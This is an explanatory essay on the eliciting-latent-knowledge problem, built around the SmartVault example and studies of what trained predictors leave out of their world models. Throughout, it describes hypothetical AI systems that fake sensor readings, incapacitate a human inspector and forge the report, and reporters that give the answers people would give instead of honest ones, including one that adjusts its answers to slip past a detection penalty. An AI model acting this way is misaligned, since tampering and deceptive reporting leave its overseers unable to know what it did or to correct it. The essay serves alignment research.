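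Christiano and colleagues treat the question as one about an object in the world, whoever asks it. By their criteria, too, a fact that doesn't affect any sensor reading can't affect the loss, so accurate predictions give no reason to think the predictor has kept track of it. But on their view, the predictor would then be ignorant of a real fact, and the owner would still have lost the diamond.

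## What can a perfect predictor still leave out of its model?

A perfect predictor can leave out anything that doesn't affect the readings it has to predict. The diamond's location usually affects them, because a camera points at the pedestal, but a sufficiently thorough plan could make the readings the same wherever the diamond is.

Suppose a plan takes over every sensor in the SmartVault and makes each one report what it would have reported if the vault had done nothing all night. The readings contain no trace of the takeover, and no later step undoes it. The sensors would then record the same readings whatever else the plan did, whether it left the diamond in place or dropped it through a hatch into a van.

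The predictor receives the whole plan before it makes its forecast, so it can infer that the false readings will never stop. Once they start, it no longer needs to track the real diamond. It still needs to model how a diamond looks on camera, because the false video shows one that behaves just as the real one would have on a quiet night. The predictor already has a variable for the real diamond, so it can save computation by leaving that variable set to "on the pedestal" and using it to predict the picture. A *lazy predictor* is one that forecasts readings perfectly but stops tracking facts that no longer affect any reading.

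With a lazy predictor, even the direct translator can give a wrong answer. If someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator looks up the predictor's only diamond variable and answers yes, even if the diamond has gone through the hatch. The question is unambiguous, and the plan contains enough information to answer it.

The human simulator would also answer yes, but it would be ignoring a theft that the predictor had inferred. A lazy predictor never infers the theft, so the direct translator has no theft to report. A reporter could try to infer the theft from the plan, but it would then be making a new inference instead of translating what is in the predictor's model.

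The translator confidently answers "yes" because the predictor reuses the variable. If the predictor had deleted it instead, the translator could have answered that it didn't know, which would have warned the owner. A good translator should arguably recognize that the variable stands for the pictured diamond after the takeover, not the real one, but it could then only answer "unknown".

Christiano and colleagues ask only that the system not give an answer when it unambiguously knows that another is better. Answering "yes" meets this standard, because a lazy predictor doesn't know that "no" is better. A reporter could therefore meet it while the owner loses the diamond.

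Nobody has shown that training would produce such a predictor. But it would forecast as well as one that tracked the diamond, using slightly less computation. Christiano and colleagues also want a method that works even in the worst case.

### What does it cost to ignore the diamond?

Suppose that each plan with a false video determines whether the vault removes the diamond, and that 60 percent of these plans remove it. A predictor could work out what happens under each plan, or it could skip that work and use the 60 percent base rate for all of them.

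If the false video never fails, the two predictors make identical forecasts, so ignoring the diamond costs nothing.

Now suppose that the false video fails on 2 percent of nights, whatever the plan. The picture flickers, and the camera then shows the real pedestal. The diligent predictor knows whether the pedestal will be empty if this happens. The lazy one gives a probability of 0.6 to an empty pedestal and 0.4 to the diamond, so on nights when the video fails its average extra loss is

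−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673 nats.

Averaged over all nights, the extra loss is 0.02 × 0.673 ≈ 0.0135 nats, so a perfect predictor has to track the diamond under these plans. It also has to track the diamond if the takeover misses even one sensor whose readings depend on it.

The added loss from ignoring the diamond shrinks in proportion to the chance that the video fails. If the video fails on one night in a million, the added loss is less than a millionth of a nat. A predictor with that much added loss is not perfect, but a real training process would get almost no signal to correct the omission. The failure also has to occur within the period that the predictor forecasts for there to be any added loss. If the predictor forecasts only one night and the false video won't fail until next week, ignoring the diamond adds no loss.

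### A new AI that the predictor cannot follow

Under the takeover plan, the predictor's model must at least include the takeover, but another kind of plan might let it leave out even that. Suppose the plan is to build a new AI system, more capable than the predictor, and put it in charge of the vault. The predictor can't work out what the new system will do, but it can predict that the sensors will show a quiet night regardless. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

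The new system might keep the readings normal by guarding the diamond, or it might steal the diamond and fake the readings. The forecast is the same either way, so once the plan switches the new system on, a predictor can save computation by replacing its model of the real vault with its model of a quiet night. The direct translator will then report that the diamond is in the vault. It may also report that nobody has tampered with the sensors, because the model of a quiet night includes no tampering.

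After a takeover, the predictor could track the diamond but doesn't need to, whereas here it may be unable to. Assuming perfect prediction doesn't remove this limit, because the assumption guarantees only enough computing power to make the forecasts, and these forecasts don't require working out the new system's moves.

The example works only if the predictor assigns probability 1 to the readings looking normal. If the new system might let the camera show the real pedestal, the predictor would need the right probability that the pedestal was empty, and ignoring the diamond could again make its predictions less accurate.

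### Can people still use a lazy predictor safely?

The owner can ask about the sensors instead of the diamond. The predictor can leave the diamond out of its model without hurting the forecast only if the sensor takeover is permanent, so it has to determine that the plan includes a permanent takeover. The direct translator can then truthfully answer "Will anyone tamper with the sensors?", and the owner can reject the plan without learning where the diamond would go. Rejecting all tampering also rules out plans that fake the video and leave the diamond alone, but the owner loses little by this.

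This works for the takeover but may fail for the new AI system, where the owner would have to ask something like "Does the plan build an AI system that could tamper with the sensors?" The owner started with a simple question about an object in a room and now also needs one about sensors and another about AI systems. Other plans may require more questions, and nobody has shown that a fixed list would cover them all. But in each example, some question exposes the problem, so neither shows that the owner's task is impossible.

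The owner can lose the diamond even if no part of the system knows where it went. Every plan that produces a video falsely showing the diamond in the vault gets a high rating. If the search picks one of these plans at random, and 60 percent of them remove the diamond, the owner has a 60 percent chance of losing it. A more optimistic reply is that a system can't exploit what it doesn't know. This is a good reply to the fear that the AI will use its knowledge of whether the diamond is in the vault to turn against the owner at a well-chosen moment, at least if the same system makes the predictions and the plans. It doesn't address the risk that the search picks a harmful plan by chance.

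The predictor and the planner may also be separate systems, and the planner may know more. A planner can know why it included each step, while the predictor sees only the finished sequence, much as a plagiarist knows where a passage came from and a reader may not. This weakens the optimistic reply, because the planner might exploit something the predictor doesn't know. One possible remedy is to let the reporter read the planner's internal computation as well. Another is to build the predictor, planner and reporter as small components on top of one large shared network, so that most of what any of them knows is in the shared part.

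A planner that tries every sequence of actions has no knowledge of its own to elicit. But Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic system might use learned models to choose actions or guide the search, and that people would then want to elicit knowledge from each of those models.

Access to a learned planner would help if that planner had planned the theft, but it wouldn't guarantee an answer about the diamond. If training rewards the planner only for highly rated videos, it has to predict that the false video will be rated highly, but it doesn't have to track the real diamond any more than the predictor does.

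The owner might also apply the same safety methods to the new AI system and ask it where the diamond is. That could work if the owner notices that the plan builds such a system and if they can train a reporter for it, but choosing a plan only for its video doesn't ensure either.

### Does a nearly perfect predictor have a correct map?

Experiments have tested whether a trained network can predict accurately while having a poor model of the world. They don't involve misleading sensor readings, but they show what a network may fail to learn even when its predictions look excellent.

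Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network had to predict the next direction without being given a map. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third on random walks. For all three, the top prediction was a legal turn almost 100 percent of the time. Of the routes the first network generated, 97 percent were the shortest possible.

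The researchers then took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. On a real map, both routes in a pair must allow the same continuations. The three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on this test, where a correct map scores 1. The researchers also added detours by replacing about one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, and the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99 to 6 percent. When they reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they found streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above other streets.

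The same paper uses a simple game to explain how a model can make good predictions while leaving out so much. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that represents nothing about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will still predict a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

An exact predictor cannot fail in this way. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model gives positive probability to exactly the legal next steps after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal longer sequences. A predictor that confused two intersections in Manhattan would eventually get a turn wrong. A lazy predictor is different because no later sensor reading can show that it has lost track of the diamond. The taxi networks therefore provide evidence about nearly perfect predictors,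 but little about what a perfect one could leave out.

A network that behaves strangely may also still have a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there, with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent a different intersection, next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit.

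According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but makes errors because it loses track of its position on it. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, so it can confuse them when the signal for its current position is weak. This tends to happen late in a ride that is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

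The other two networks did much worse on the same test, as the last column of the table shows.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Score for pairs of routes | Valid routes with 10% detours | Intersections readable from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

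In the original study, a simple classifier trained on these two networks' activations still identified the current intersection in more than 90 percent of examples. That average may depend heavily on busy intersections, whereas the last column counts every intersection equally. Even so, only one of the three networks has a good map of nearly the whole city, and checking only whether their predicted turns are legal doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

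A network can also predict everything in its training data and still miss what the data imply. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obeyed a simple rule. In one, moving right always undid moving left, so if moving left led from state 2 to state 1, moving right had to lead from 1 back to 2. They left some of these implied moves out of the training data and then tested the networks on them. Networks trained to predict the next state from the current one fitted the training data but got fewer than 1 percent of the missing moves right, averaged over three kinds of rule. Networks that saw the same paths without the intermediate states, and so had to combine actions internally, got 96 percent right.

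Detkov and Thomson explain the failure with a simplified model in which each state *s* is a vector *x*ₛ, each action *a* is a matrix *M*ₐ, and a matrix *U* turns the result into a prediction. The prediction is *UM*ₐ*x*ₛ. If *G* is any invertible matrix, replacing every *M*ₐ with *GM*ₐ and *U* with *UG*⁻¹ gives

*UG*⁻¹*GM*ₐ*x*ₛ = *UM*ₐ*x*ₛ,

so every prediction stays the same. But the replacement changes *M*ₐ*x*ₛ, the model's internal result of taking the action. Nothing in the training therefore makes "the state reached by moving left from 2" match the model's own representation of state 1, and without that match the rule about left and right has no hold on the missing moves. A perfect predictor, which must also be right about untried plans, would have to predict those moves correctly. It could do so without having one shared representation of each state, as long as its predictions came out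 right.

### Do predictors learn more than their forecasts need?

The closest experimental parallel to a lazy predictor comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to predict the next move from the moves so far, and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Many reconstructed boards were wrong, but they often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the next move. In a separate test, several types of network tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

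These networks seem to neglect details that don't affect the next prediction but can matter later in the game. A predictor that keeps only a running summary of the game would eventually make mistakes if it dropped those details. One that rereads all the moves each time could predict perfectly while computing only what it needs for the next move. The SmartVault's predictor can leave out less because it must forecast the rest of the video, so it can ignore the diamond only if no later frame depends on it.

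The same paper also tested a network on planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the positions. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's law, this force is

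*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had used Newtonian mechanics to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces.

Its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

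The planet's mass makes this comparison harder to interpret. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. Even a perfect predictor of positions would therefore hardly need to estimate it, much as a lazy predictor doesn't need to track the diamond. This can't explain the whole failure, because the distance does affect the orbit and the network's formulas were wrong about that too.

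Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the problem to how the network received the positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to recover. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up.

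What their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given only the last two represented the gravitational force almost exactly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. With the last 100, the *R*² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the network represented the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. It seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve.

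The network that was given more of the past also predicted better, probably because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. The more accurate predictor thus represented the force less exactly. But unlike a lazy predictor, it still had the information needed to calculate the planet's acceleration, because the sun's pull was the same in every simulated system and the planet's position was therefore enough. The network represented this information in terms of ellipses instead of forces. This is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a predictor uses to model the world and the concepts people use, and a good enough translator could convert one into the other.

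## Why does a perfect predictor not give honest answers?

The predictor and the reporter are trained on different losses. The predictor's loss measures only how accurate its forecasts are. In the detailed set-up that Christiano and colleagues sketch, a person sets the reporter's loss by watching the whole video, asking a question that seems to have a clear answer, and grading the reply. A good answer gets a loss of zero.

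The forecasting loss does not depend on the reporter's answers. If the reporter answered "yes" to every question, the forecasts would be just as good. Even the lowest possible forecasting loss is therefore no evidence that the reporter is honest. A perfect predictor gives the reporter good information, but the reporter's training determines how it uses that information.

### Why do both reporters get the same training loss?

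Suppose people label 10,000 nights by watching the video and reading the action plan. The diamond stays in plain view on 9,000 nights, and a burglar takes it in plain view on the other 1,000. In the earlier notation, each night's label is *H*(*q*, *v*, *a*), the answer that a person infers from the video and the actions. The human simulator computes the same answer. It has the same footage as the labeller, because during training the reporter works from what the model infers after receiving the later video. The human simulator's loss is therefore zero on all 10,000 nights, and it would be zero even if some labels were false.

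The direct translator answers *T*(*q*, *z*), using what the predictor has inferred. Its loss is zero on any night when the label is true and the predictor's model is right about the diamond. Both conditions hold when everything happens in plain view, so the direct translator also has zero loss on all 10,000 nights. Both reporters would still have zero loss after another million nights of the same kind. The direct translator can never have a lower loss than the human simulator on labels that people infer from the video, because the human simulator already matches every one of them.

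Because the losses are equal, the result depends on which reporter training finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues say this isn't obvious, but they find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. An earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, expresses the same hope but adds that predicting a person's answers is also a natural thing to learn, especially for a system whose main task involves predicting people. The SmartVault's predictor would be such a system, because it has to anticipate burglars.

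Christiano and colleagues doubt that stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would be enough to solve this problem. The reporter could learn to model people by itself, and that might still be simpler than translating.

A more direct remedy is to have the vault's operator label cases that would fool an ordinary viewer. As the hundred camera vulnerabilities showed, a reporter that reasons in human terms may still match every label. It would fail only later, on an attack that relies on concepts humans lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that corrupts a computer's memory through a physical effect in its transistors, under conditions that look harmless to any person.

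People could use AI assistants to extend their understanding and then label harder cases. But the predictor may acquire knowledge that people and their assistants could not acquire with a similar amount of computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the predictor has such knowledge, a reporter that reasons in the best terms people can reach would match all the labels and still miss some tampering. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of the 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center says it suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem, and it expects a solution to need a penalty that depends on how the reporter works inside as well as on what it answers.

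### What if some of the labels are wrong?

The argument about equal losses assumes both that the predictor is perfect and that every label is true. The assumption about labels favors the direct translator, because false labels can put it at a disadvantage.

Suppose that on 100 of the 10,000 nights a reflection in the display case makes an empty pedestal look occupied, and the labellers say that the diamond is there. The human simulator gives the same wrong answer and gets full marks. The direct translator correctly answers that the diamond is gone, so the labellers mark it wrong 100 times. Training therefore favours the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that perform perfectly, and also that a risk remains even when the training feedback is always correct.

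Only systematic errors have this effect. If the labellers press the wrong key at random on one night in a hundred, neither reporter can anticipate the slips, and both lose the same amount on average. But a good model of people will reproduce mistakes that follow from how people interpret the footage.

If training requires the exact words a person would use, it can penalise the direct translator even for true answers. There are many correct ways to say that the diamond has gone, and choosing the labeller's way requires a good model of the labeller. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that trainers grade an answer by generating an alternative and assigning a loss of 1 if the original is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should then rarely be penalised for its phrasing.

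Christiano and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the damage from wrong labels. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment more often. Trainers could look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing cases, and check or discard them. Needing less data would also help. A reporter that learns from 10,000 labels only needs an error rate well below one in 10,000, but a billion labels without a single mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion. They think even that may be achievable with enough care.

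They set label errors aside partly because of this optimism and partly because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, so correcting the labels would not be enough. They also expect that any method that favoured the direct translator with perfect labels would still favour it with a small number of errors, though nobody can tell how small that number must be until such a method exists. They acknowledge that others disagree about the priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had treated data quality as a central obstacle for sufficiently powerful systems.

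A model trained on false labels can still represent the correct answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on text without Bob to test how well they could recover the correct answer when Bob was present and the model's output was wrong. They found representations of the correct answer that persisted in the Bob cases. The researchers knew the correct answers and could check the probes against them, but the vault's owner cannot do this when the tampering is undetectable.

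Harris and colleagues use imperfect labels by training a language model on judgments of varying quality and telling it how good each judge is. After training, they ask it for the answers an ideal judge would accept. If no ideal judge took part in training, the method still relies on the model to generalize as intended.

### Why do better forecasts not help?

A better predictor improves the information available to the human simulator, but not the way the human simulator interprets it. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* gives a formula for how an ideally rational person would answer a question *q* after observing *ω*:

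HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*)).

Here *s* is a possible history of the world, and O(*s*) is what the person would observe if *s* were true. The person keeps the histories that fit the observations, weighs them by how likely they seemed beforehand, and answers from those. The human simulator does the same with the predictor's forecast in place of *ω*. A perfect forecast makes *ω* as accurate as possible, but P still contains the person's own beliefs about what causes what. Two histories that lead to the same observations get the same answer, however accurate the forecast is. Extra sensors would enlarge *ω* and separate some of these histories, but the reporter would still reason the same way.

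Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of plans, the vault stops the robber 1 percent of the time, and another 1 percent of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2 percent of cases.

Some of these plans have a harmless-looking feature, *X*, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. Such reads can corrupt nearby memory, a first step towards corrupting the camera feed. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns a 49 percent chance of tampering when a plan has *X*. People can notice *X* but don't see its significance, so their estimate stays at 1 percent. Both assign a 1 percent chance to stopping the robber.

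The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for the diamond being safe. The diamond looks safe in either case, so the predictor assigns a probability of about 50 percent to it looking safe.

The human simulator starts from that forecast and explains it as a person would. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, at 1 percent each. If the diamond looks safe, each explanation therefore gets about half the probability. Writing P_H for the person's probabilities and P_AI for the predictor's, the human simulator computes

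P(tampering | *X*) = P_H(tampering | *X*, looks safe) × P_AI(looks safe | *X*) ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The calculation needs no other term because tampering always makes the diamond look safe. The same calculation gives a 25 percent chance that the diamond is safe. The table gives more detailed figures, assuming that tampering and defence are independent in both models.

| Given a plan with *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
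|---|---|---|
| The diamond looks safe | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| The vault tampers with the sensors | 49% | 24.9% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both tampering and a safe diamond | 0.49% | 0.25% |

The two reporters agree about what the camera will show but disagree about why. On a night when the camera shows the diamond, the direct translator gives a 99 percent chance of tampering, and the human simulator gives 50 percent. Labels would not correct the human simulator here, because a person who thinks the two explanations are equally likely can't label the case confidently.

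A better predictor can make the human simulator's answer worse. Suppose a worse predictor had never learned what *X* does. It would give only a 2 percent chance that the diamond will look safe, and the human simulator would split this into 1 percent for tampering and 1 percent for a safe diamond. Its answer about the diamond would be correct. With the perfect predictor, the chance that the diamond looks safe rises to its true value of about 50 percent, and the human simulator's estimate that the diamond *is* safe rises from 1 to 25 percent, although the true chance is still 1 percent.

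The example also suggests a way to detect the human simulator. If it treated tampering and a safe diamond as independent, it would give the two together a probability of about 6 percent, since 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. It actually gives them 0.25 percent. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent, which is the share among the nights when the diamond looks safe.) This strong negative correlation arises for the same reason as in the fire alarm example, where smoke made tampering less likely. Trainers could penalise a reporter whose answers show this correlation. But a real vault might have the resources for only one of the two actions, and then the direct translator would also report a negative correlation, though a weaker one.

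A dishonest reporter could get around this penalty by starting from the human simulator's answers and adjusting them until the suspicious correlation disappeared. To know which way to adjust them, it would need to find out where people misjudge the chance that the diamond will look safe. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a much smaller model might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor a trillion times the size of the human model, and an intermediate model only twice the human model's size that already reveals many of the human errors. Consulting the intermediate model could take much less computation than translating honestly.

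A simpler proposal from the Alignment Research Center's contest was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator can't distinguish situations that lead to the same video. The Center replied that a reporter could vary its answers without being any more honest. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

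### What if the predictor knows every law of its world?

In the vault example, one may suspect that the predictor has failed to understand something. Christiano and colleagues therefore also describe a world whose laws are completely known, John Conway's Game of Life. The game has no players. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

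The people in this example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square of the grid. From how these counts change, they have worked out that their world contains several kinds of object. An "A" has four cells and stays still, while a "D" has five and moves diagonally. They also know roughly how often each kind appears. When a region changes in a way they can't follow, they call it "active".

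The predictor receives the same counts but models the cells. It starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys the rules. When new counts arrive, it discards the histories that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If its starting probabilities are right, it is a perfect predictor. It may still be uncertain, because different arrangements of cells can have the same counts.

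The predictor can use the rules to infer more from the counts than people do. Suppose a square contains three live cells, with none near its edges, and contains four at the next step. Only an L-shaped arrangement of three cells can do this. The empty corner of the L has three live neighbours and comes to life, which completes a two-by-two square called a *block*. Each cell of a block has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell beside the block has more than two live neighbours, so no new cells come to life and the block never changes.

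A *tub* is another arrangement of four live cells that stays still. The cells are directly above, below, left and right of an empty cell. Each has two live neighbours, so it survives. A dead cell needs exactly three live neighbours to come to life, but the empty cell in the middle has four and no other dead cell has more than two. The count is four at every step, as for a block.

Suppose "A" means the block, but people don't know that tubs exist and call any still group of four cells an "A". Based on the counts before the group settled, the predictor assigns a probability of 90 percent to a tub and 10 percent to a block. When asked for the probability that the square contains an A, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories with a block there and answers 10 percent. The human simulator uses only the predicted counts, which show four cells that never move, and answers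 that there is almost certainly an A.

When a moving object is about to hit the group, what remains after the collision can depend on whether the group is a block or a tub. A perfect predictor therefore has to distinguish the two, but the human simulator still ignores the difference.

If every group of four in the training data is a block, both reporters again have zero loss. If the data also include tubs, people will label those "A" too, and these systematic errors favour the human simulator. So in this world, the assumption of error-free labels holds only if people label no tubs.

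*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an earlier version of the example with higher stakes. People build thick walls of still patterns to protect something behind them. An adversary can turn part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates its own cell count so that it looks exactly like a still pattern. If asked whether the wall is intact, the human simulator would say yes while the adversary passed through.

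### Why might imitation be easier than translation?

When two reporters have the same loss, trainers can try to favour one by adding a penalty for complexity. At first sight, the penalty should favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain everything people believe about their world and a method for drawing conclusions from it. The direct translator needs only a record of how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. In the Game of Life, a translator for "A" has to store the four-cell shape of a block, while the human simulator has to store all the rules about how objects move, decay and collide.

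The comparison can reverse if the objects are large. Suppose the human model takes 5,000 bits to write down and has names for five kinds of object. If each kind is a pattern in a box of 10 by 10 cells, the translator can store each pattern in 100 bits, one per cell, or 500 bits in all. If the boxes are 100 by 100, it may need 50,000 bits. The human model barely grows, because people still describe an object by its size, its movement and how often it appears, and only the numbers get longer. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the translator can become more complex than the human model, and a complexity penalty would then favour the human simulator. This doesn't always happen, since a very regular pattern has a short description however large it is.

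The translator might also avoid storing the patterns. In the real world, it could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur deep in the earth, then search the predictor's model for whatever fits. Christiano and colleagues think this could make an honest reporter much shorter. The main difficulty is preventing the search from returning the human simulator, whose answers also agree with everything people believe about diamonds.

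A penalty for computation time has a similar problem. To check whether a region contains a particular pattern, the translator has to look at every cell of the pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator works with counts, and its work grows more slowly if people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, as Christiano and colleagues assume. For large enough objects, the human simulator would then be faster as well as shorter.

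"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents computation as a more hopeful basis for favoring honesty than complexity. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to find out what happened, and the direct translator can reuse the result. The human simulator has to reason from the observations again, even to answer one simple question. If trainers could find questions that made this reasoning hard enough, answering honestly might be faster. The questions would have to be harder for the human simulator than for the direct translator, because something like an encrypted message might defeat both reporters equally.

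Trainers could also use the order in which the predictor simulates events. If it simulates the night from beginning to end, the direct translator can report a theft as soon as the simulation reaches it. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because a clue such as a tear in the fake screen might appear later. Penalising the reporter for each stage of the predictor's computation it relies on should therefore favour the direct translator.

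Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this too. A very competent robber first makes sure that the camera will keep showing the diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the robber controls the camera, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it really will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop at that point and say that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

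These counterexamples depend on how the predictor and the human model compare. The Alignment Research Center listed the conditions that make the problem hardest for contestants:

- The predictor's concepts are so different from human ones that the translation is very complex.
- The predictor's model is much larger than the human model, and each human concept depends on a sizeable share of it.
- People's questions are easy enough that the human simulator can answer them as well as the direct translator with little computation.
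- It is sometimes possible to tell what people will believe before it is possible to tell what is true.

Nothing in the definition of a perfect predictor rules out these conditions, though nobody has shown that real predictors meet all of them, and the contest allowed entrants to argue that some were impossible or inconsistent. To forecast perfectly, a predictor may have to model the world in much finer detail than people do, as the one in the Game of Life does. The more detail it uses, the more work the direct translator may have to do, while the human simulator's work stays about the same because it depends mainly on the human model.

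## Could we ask a perfect predictor about more sensors instead?

If people can't trust the reporter's answers, they could instead ask the predictor for readings from more sensors, since it forecasts readings perfectly. A plan that feeds an old picture to a camera may not fool a microphone by the door or a scale under the pedestal. The owner could install such sensors, or ask the predictor what they would have shown if they had been there.

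### Adding real sensors

Suppose the search has found 1,000 plans that protect the diamond and 1,000 that remove it but fool the camera. People approve all of them, so a random choice loses the diamond half the time. The owner then installs a scale, and only ten of the plans that remove the diamond fool that too. The predictor correctly forecasts an empty scale for the other 990, people reject them, and the risk from a random choice falls to about 1 percent. But the search may still favour the ten remaining tricks, since fooling the sensors can produce good readings more reliably than protecting the diamond does.

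Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, perhaps with cameras watching each other, but they don't want to rely on them because the approach may fail once systems are capable enough and their plans complicated enough. If it does work, that is a lucky fact about particular systems, and they want a method that works in the worst case. They also think it dangerous and unstable for an owner to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

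Sending someone to look doesn't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues treat a human inspector as one more sensor, with a written report as its reading. In the case that worries them most, the SmartVault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. A perfect predictor would forecast that report as accurately as it forecasts a doctored video.

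The owner might instead keep some sensors secret. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses this idea, and claims only that the failures it describes are possible. People don't train the predictor on the secret sensors, but they check the readings before labelling the reporter's training cases. If a hidden microphone picks up footsteps on a night when the video shows nobody, they may realise that the diamond has gone. A human simulator that uses only the video would then get the label wrong.

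The counterexample is a better human simulator that also predicts the hidden microphone's reading and answers as a person would who had both the video and the sound. This doesn't have to take much more computation. The system may detect the microphone, or infer from the owner's past behaviour where one is likely to be. It doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can work out what a sensor would pick up and assume that people will see the result.

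A defender of the proposal, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, answers that people control the training data. They could use only data from before they installed the microphone, and leave out any record of their own actions. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that this changes the problem, since a system that knew little enough about what people can observe might have to assume that they observe everything. But it is hard to know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones. A predictor without that knowledge would also predict badly whenever a reading depended on somebody using a microphone.

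The same defender proposes a more ingenious scheme, in which people train a judge that receives the actions, the video and the microphone's recording. They stage some nights so that only the recording reveals what happened. When the judge rates plans, people always give it a silent recording. No plan can then improve its rating by fooling the microphone, so the real microphone might remain a trustworthy check.

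This removes the reward for fooling the microphone, but a plan could still fool it by accident, for instance by taking over the computer that stores every sensor's data. The silent recording also hides evidence from the judge. If a theft would be audible but not visible, the judge approves the plan, and the owner finds out only after the vault has carried it out. If the owner then discards the plans that the microphone catches and searches again, the surviving plans will be those that fool the microphone.

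### Asking about sensors that nobody built

People can ask a predictor what a sensor would show without installing it, so they can ask about thousands of sensors. To train such a predictor, they repeatedly choose a sensor and its position at random, install it, and record what it shows. The new model, which the Alignment Research Center calls Predict+, learns to forecast a sensor's reading from its description, such as a position and three angles for a camera. People then ask what many different sensors would show under a proposed plan and check the answers for signs of tampering.

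This has an advantage over training a reporter on human labels. The correct answers come from instruments, so a reflection that would fool human labellers can't lead to a false answer in the data.

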